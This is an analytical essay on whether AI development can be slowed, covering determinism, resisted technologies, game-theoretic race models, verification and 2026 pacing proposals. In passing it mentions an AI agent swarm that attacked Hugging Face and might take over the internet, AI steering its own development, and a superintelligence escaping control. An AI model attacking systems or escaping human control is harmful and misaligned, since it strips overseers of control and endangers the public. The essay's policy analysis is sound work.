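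The researchers also ran nearly 6,000 discussions in which agents represented simulated people. An agent had more influence if it wrote longer messages, cooperated less, asked for specific amounts or spoke later. Of the five underlying models, Claude Opus 5 was the most influential and Mistral Large the least. In a real assembly of agents, people who could afford a better model or knew how to instruct it would have more say, an inequality that choosing members by lot is meant to remove.

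In the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, Liz Barry and Joseph Gubbels criticize simulations that replace people's voices with an algorithm's version of them. One of Anthis and colleagues' results supports this concern. When the agents had to write a policy on groups of AI agents, without dividing any money, they agreed at the first opportunity in all 1,000 discussions. The researchers switched to budgets because they needed a task on which the agents would disagree.

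## Whether a society can carry out its choice

If the citizens of a country deliberate and agree that they want AI to develop slowly, they may still not get their way, because AI companies and other countries have their own reasons to hurry. Technological determinists go further and think that technology follows much the same path whatever people want. If they are right, there is little point in asking the public to choose a future.

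### The case for inevitability

In *The future of AI is already written*, the founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, make the determinist case (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025). They compare humanity to a stream that reaches the bottom of a valley whatever barriers people put in its way.

Their main evidence is that different people often invent the same thing at about the same time. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way of smelting aluminium. Ten years earlier, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day. Societies that had no contact also arrived at similar technologies. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, he found irrigated fields, street grids, tax officials and a standing army, although the civilisations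 of Mexico and Europe had developed separately for more than 10,000 years.

Barnett and colleagues argue that people may be able to delay or regulate a technology that offers quick and overwhelming advantages, but can't forgo it. They don't think the usual counterexamples, nuclear power and human cloning, refute this. Countries could give up nuclear power because coal and gas do much the same job, but many built nuclear weapons, which have no substitute. Human cloning would take decades to give any country an advantage, so one generation's restraint proves little. They put AI that replaces workers completely among the technologies people can't forgo, because a tool that only helps workers still needs them. They welcome this, in an essay that ends with a job advertisement, because they expect great wealth and longer lives.

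The evidence from simultaneous invention is sound, but it concerns things that hardly anyone wanted to prevent. Nobody knows how soon aluminium would have become cheap if every government had banned smelting. The comparison with Mexico is weaker. The Aztecs had wheeled toys but no carts, and they had no steel or guns, which put them at a great disadvantage when the Spanish arrived.

The concession about delay matters more, because twenty years is a long time for people trying to learn how to control superintelligence before someone builds it, even if it is short in the history of civilisation. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022) suspects that people who worry about AI have a similar habit of treating any economic pressure as irresistible and any delay that isn't permanent as no delay at all.

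Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objects that the argument doesn't account for the possibility that humanity will get better at acting together. No institution could have organised a worldwide ban on a chemical in 1519, but in 1987 governments agreed to phase out those destroying the ozone layer. It helped that manufacturers could find substitutes.

Determinists can still worry about the outcome. *Water above the ocean*, a reply to Mechanize by someone who shares much of its determinism, argues that governments that no longer depend on their citizens' work may not treat them well.

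### Joy and Kurzweil

Twenty-five years before the Mechanize essay, Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, argued that people could reject some technologies and would have to. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) worried about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics because their products might be able to copy themselves, and because a small group could misuse them with knowledge alone, whereas a nuclear bomb also requires rare materials. He proposed *relinquishment*, which means not developing the most dangerous technologies and not pursuing certain kinds of knowledge that lead to them.

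Joy's model for giving up a dangerous technology was the American decision to abandon biological weapons unconditionally. The United States had realised that these weapons take enormous effort to create but are then easy to copy, so its own programme would end up helping its enemies. A treaty banned them in 1972. Joy called this a shining example, but the Soviet Union signed the treaty and secretly kept developing the weapons for nearly twenty years. Joy did recognise that compliance would be hard to verify, because inspectors have to distinguish forbidden work from permitted work. That is harder with a commercial technology than with a bomb.

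The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose predictions had alarmed Joy, shared many of Joy's fears but disagreed with his remedy. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) argued that giving up whole fields would be "economic suicide", deny treatment to people with cancer, and push research underground, where only the least responsible people would continue it. He preferred what he called fine-grained relinquishment. For example, nanotechnologists could agree never to build a machine that can copy itself in the natural environment, but continue all their other work.

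Restrictions are less likely to drive research underground for today's most advanced AI than for viruses, because a few companies build the leading models in huge data centres. *On Inevitability* observes that so few people can do this work that they keep moving between the same firms. It is odd to call the work inevitable when it depends on so few people. But secrecy may get easier as costs fall. If the cost of building a system of a given ability halved every year, one that costs $10 billion today would cost about $10 million in ten years.

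### Technologies that people turned down

Grace thinks people slow down valuable technologies all the time. From the 1970s until the 2000s, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a common bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Technologies can also be delayed when nobody objects to them. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but no one tried hard to make a drug from it until 1939, even though bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. If economic forces were as strong as determinists describe, they should have produced penicillin sooner.

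Her research group, AI Impacts, collects what it calls *resisted technological temptations*. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* defines these as cases where someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm that would fall on others. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists more than a dozen, and the group has studied three of them closely:

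- **Geoengineering.** Cooling the planet, for instance by spreading particles in the upper atmosphere, might cost $1 billion to $10 billion a year and be worth a thousand times as much. Climate scientists and campaigners have prevented most of the necessary research.
- **Nuclear power.** Some countries have banned it, and others have made it expensive. AI Impacts says that safety regulation has made American plants ten times as costly to build.
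- **Challenge trials.** Researchers might have finished testing covid vaccines more than a month sooner by deliberately infecting volunteers, but ethical rules stood in the way.

The table compares these and a few other technologies with AI. The ratings are rough.

| Technology | Who would profit | Military advantage | Ease of copying or hiding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | Mostly the public | Little | One country could afford it, but everyone would notice |
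| Nuclear power | Partly its owners | Some, through the link to weapons | Plants are large and visible |
| Challenge trials | Mostly the public | None | Easy to run, but regulators would see the results |
| Human cloning | Few people, after decades | Little | A good laboratory could try it in secret |
| Biological weapons | Hardly anyone | Some | Easy to copy and hide |
| Nuclear weapons | Hardly anyone | Enormous | The materials are hard to get |
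| Advanced AI | Its developers, within years | Probably very large | Training the best models is hard to hide, but finished ones are easy to copy |

None of the other technologies combines a large private profit with a large military advantage. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* says the biggest reason to doubt its three cases is that nobody knows who could have collected the gains. Pfizer, for example, might have earned little extra by finishing its covid vaccine earlier, whereas AI companies expect to earn a great deal.

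Nuclear weapons are the closest match to advanced AI in military value. Mechanize's founders treat them as proof that restraint fails, but *On Inevitability* notes that Indonesia, Sweden and Switzerland once wanted them, and only nine countries have them today. Treaties, inspections and promises of protection from allies kept the number down, though they didn't stop the first countries from building the bomb. With superintelligence, the first builder alone might cause a catastrophe. AI Impacts makes a similar point about nuclear power. Two power stations are about twice as dangerous as one, but a single AI system might endanger everyone, so restraint that worked as well as it has on nuclear power would not be enough.

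Past cases of technological restraint help show how it works. A company that built a nuclear reactor without permission would disgrace itself as well as break the law, so it would lose far more than the fine. Limits on the use of nuclear power also slowed its development, because builders who completed fewer plants learned less about making them cheaply. Barring AI companies from selling their best models might slow AI development in the same way, although the companies could still use those models for their own research. A taboo can also collapse quickly. After one prominent scientist broke the taboo on geoengineering research in 2006, the number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold within two years.

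### The race as a game

Companies and governments often say that they would slow down if their rivals did. Whether an agreement to do so could hold depends on what each side gains by breaking it. In the earlier example, two developers each gain 4 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gains 3 and the other gets nothing. Each should hold back if it thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to do so. Game theorists call this a *stag hunt*, after Jean-Jacques Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all keep to their posts. Any of them can leave to catch a hare, which is a smaller but certain meal. Every hunter would rather have a share of the stag, so each will stay if he trusts the others to stay.

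If racing alone yields 5 instead of 3, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, and the game is a *prisoner's dilemma*. Both sides race and get 2 each, when they could have had 4 each by holding back. Even a developer that is certain its rival will hold back gains by racing, so trust doesn't solve the problem.

Whether the race is a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma depends on what a lone racer would gain, which depends on whether it could control what it built. Suppose it gains 10 if it keeps control and loses 10 if it doesn't. If the chance of losing control is *q*, racing alone is worth 10 − 20*q*, which is less than the 4 from mutual restraint once *q* is above 30%. Tegmark, who puts the risk at about 90%, should therefore see a stag hunt, while LeCun, who isn't worried, should see a prisoner's dilemma. Grace (2023), in *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity*,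 points out that one side can win an ordinary arms race, but the winner of this one may be the AI. If everyone were sure that the AI would win, they would hardly need an agreement not to race, just as, in an example from Grace's earlier essay, almost nobody eats sand because almost nobody would gain by it.

Landemore and Tang think the leading companies are in a stag hunt, and so are the United States and China. The evidence about the companies is ambiguous. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all said they favour pacing, but they would also say so in a prisoner's dilemma, since each would gain if the others slowed down. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive called for a slowdown. A slowdown that preserves the current ranking suits the leader better than the companies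 behind it, which therefore have more reason to cheat.

This may not matter much among companies, because a government can change their payoffs. A penalty of more than 2 for racing makes pacing the better choice in either game, whatever the rival does.

Nobody can impose such a penalty on the United States or China. President Trump has said that pacing would give China an advantage, and even Amodei, who wants to slow down, insists that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. People who make this argument expect the leading country to gain a lasting advantage, so they are describing a prisoner's dilemma. The race would become a stag hunt if both governments came to believe that neither could control the result.

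#### What verification would change

In a stag hunt, verification can be enough by itself, because each side only needs to see that the other is keeping the agreement. In a prisoner's dilemma, it helps only if the race lasts long enough for the side that kept the agreement to respond. Suppose the two sides collect the prisoner's dilemma payoffs every month, and both race from then on once one catches the other racing. A side that cheats then earns 5 a month instead of 4 until it is caught, and 2 a month afterwards. How quickly inspectors must catch it depends on how likely the race is to end for good in any given month.

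| Chance that the race ends in a given month | Longest that cheating can go unnoticed without paying off |
|---|---|
| 10% | 10 months |
| 30% | 3 months |
| 50% | 1 month |
| 70% | No inspection is fast enough |

An agreement is easier to keep early in the race than near its end. In 2026, OpenAI was slow to understand what its own agents were doing, and foreign inspectors would see much less than its staff could. They might also struggle to interpret what they saw. AI Impacts notes that a data centre training an AI model may be hard to tell from one updating a search engine.

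### What the calls to slow down have changed

In October 2025, Tegmark's institute launched the Statement on Superintelligence, a one-sentence call for a ban. The ban would last until there is both "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in" (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). The first signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Prince Harry, and former advisers to Trump and Obama. More than 100,000 people had signed by the end of 2025.

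Russell, who also signed, said that the statement was not a ban in the usual sense, only a demand for adequate safety measures. It doesn't specify who would judge when each condition had been met. Its main effect so far has been to show that people who agree on little else can agree on this demand, but none of the leading companies has given up the goal.

Amodei, who works in the AI industry, thought in 2023 that a pause made little sense, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing his mind that September. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the entire internet. He now believed that even an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce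 the risk.

Amodei proposed that each company admit outside evaluators, whom he compared to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Companies in democratic countries would then agree to limit the rate of progress, with their governments' help where the law made this difficult. Finally, those governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. He did not want anyone to stop training models.

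*Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026) reported both men's support the same day. Musk's whole reply was "Dario is right." Trump disagreed and blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the dangers, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026) reported that two days after Amodei's essay, Trump said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

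By November there had been some progress. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators and that a White House accord had recommended similar steps across the industry. The White House had also taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting incidents. None of these measures limits how fast anyone may develop AI. Amodei now wants a law that sets such limits, including a speed limit to prevent AI from completely taking over its own development. Anthropic released a more capable model that same month, and outsiders can't tell whether it came later than it would have without his essays.

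Landemore and Tang report that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies have asked the US government to support an international slowdown. The government has not adopted the idea. These employees could do much more by refusing certain work than by signing an appeal, because few others can do that work. They may not have this power for long, because Claude already leads about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development.

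The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would go much further than Amodei's proposal. According to Reason's "Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI..." (November 2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligence and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law. One objection, as the headline suggests, is that the list of traits would cover existing systems. In November Casar gave priority to a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI, which is close to Amodei's speed limit and closer to Kurzweil's fine-grained relinquishment than to Joy's version.

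Legislation is slow even when it succeeds. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello to another tree.

Local voters have acted faster. On 3 November 2026 they sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 ballot measures across ten states, according to Political Wire's "Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure" (November 2026). Capital B's "Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects" (November 2026) reported that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents mostly complained about electricity and water bills, water use and air pollution, so these were not votes about superintelligence. A company rejected by one town can also try another town or country. But opposition to nuclear power also began at particular sites,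 and in some countries it grew into a national movement. A national shortage of data centres would slow AI, but it would also slow medical research and other work that relies on them.

### Steering without stopping

People who can't stop a technology may still be able to change which technologies arrive first. In 2002 Bostrom proposed *differential technological development*, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from the dangerous ones. He accepts a good deal of determinism, and in a later book he conjectured that unless research effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important capability that technology makes possible. Even if he is right, the order still matters, because a protective technology such as a vaccine is far more useful if it arrives before the disease.

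Drago uses this idea to argue against Mechanize in *Technocalvinism*. In *Preparing for Launch*, Fist, Burga and Hwang want the United States to put it into practice by speeding up beneficial and defensive technologies, because AI won't automatically solve the most important problems first.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a version called *defensive acceleration*, or d/acc, in 2023. He wants people to build things that favour defenders over attackers, such as air filters and ultraviolet lamps against airborne disease, more secure software, and tools that help the public correct false claims. This approach has an advantage in a prisoner's dilemma, because a country benefits from building these defences even if its rivals do nothing, so it doesn't have to trust them.

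Joy had already objected to this kind of plan, fearing that Drexler's proposed active shield against runaway nanomachines might malfunction and attack the living world. Kurzweil answered that defenders had kept the damage from computer viruses to less than a thousandth of the benefits of computing. Joy's objection doesn't apply to Buterin's air filters, but it often applies to defences made with AI, because a model that can find software flaws for a defender to repair can also find them for an attacker.

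Defences must also keep up with AI's power to do harm. If that power doubles every year and defences improve by 50% a year, the ratio of harmful power to defences grows about fourfold in five years. A one-time doubling of defences would offset less than two and a half years of that growth. Private investors are unlikely to close the gap, since protecting the general public earns much less than selling AI.

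Air filters would do little against a superintelligence that had escaped control. Buterin seems to accept that defence may not be enough. In 2025 he suggested creating a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two at a critical time. That would need the kind of international agreement that d/acc otherwise avoids.

It can be hard to tell which technologies are protective. Researchers who worried about AI safety helped develop the method of training models on people's ratings of the models' answers. This made models better behaved, but also helped make ChatGPT useful enough to become a commercial success.

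### Whether the warnings fed the race

Some people think the warnings did more harm than good. In February 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky might have done more than anyone else to speed up AGI, by getting people interested in it, helping DeepMind find funding and influencing the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing a critic, but his claim is partly true. DeepMind's founders met Peter Thiel, an important early investor, through a 2010 conference that Yudkowsky's institute organised.

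OpenAI is the clearest case. Musk and Altman both read Bostrom on superintelligence and publicly recommended him. In May 2015, a few months after the Puerto Rico conference, Altman told Musk in an email, later disclosed in court, that people almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so he thought it would be better for someone other than Google to do it first. They founded OpenAI that December with several others. Some of its staff later left to found Anthropic because they wanted to put more weight on safety. Musk signed an open letter in March 2023 asking for a six-month pause, and started xAI the same year.

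The warnings were only one cause. Neural networks began to beat other methods at recognising images in 2012, and Google, which had its own commercial reasons to pursue AI, published the design behind today's language models in 2017. Barnett and colleagues estimate that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. If that is right, the founding of OpenAI can't have brought such models forward by more than a few years. But Amodei hopes to gain about that much time by pacing, so it would be a serious loss. A consistent determinist can't blame anyone for it, since on that view somebody else would have built the same models at about the same time.

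Altman's email fits Fisher and Severini's point that believing AI is inevitable gives people a reason to build it first. Fear of AI alone would have been a reason not to build it. Tegmark, who in 2017 thought it unrealistic to slow AI down, did little at the time to challenge the belief that AI was inevitable. According to Grace, many people who feared extinction spent about fifteen years working on how to design a perfectly good superintelligence, while dismissing the idea of persuading people to slow down as hopelessly ambitious.

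Amodei admits that being ahead gives Anthropic more influence over other companies but also speeds up the whole field. He argues in defence that Anthropic has drawn its competitors into a "race to the top" on safety, partly by asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic practices had attracted them. The record is mixed. Within hours of Anthropic promising to admit outside evaluators, OpenAI made the same promise, but OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic itself have all weakened or dropped their promises to pause.
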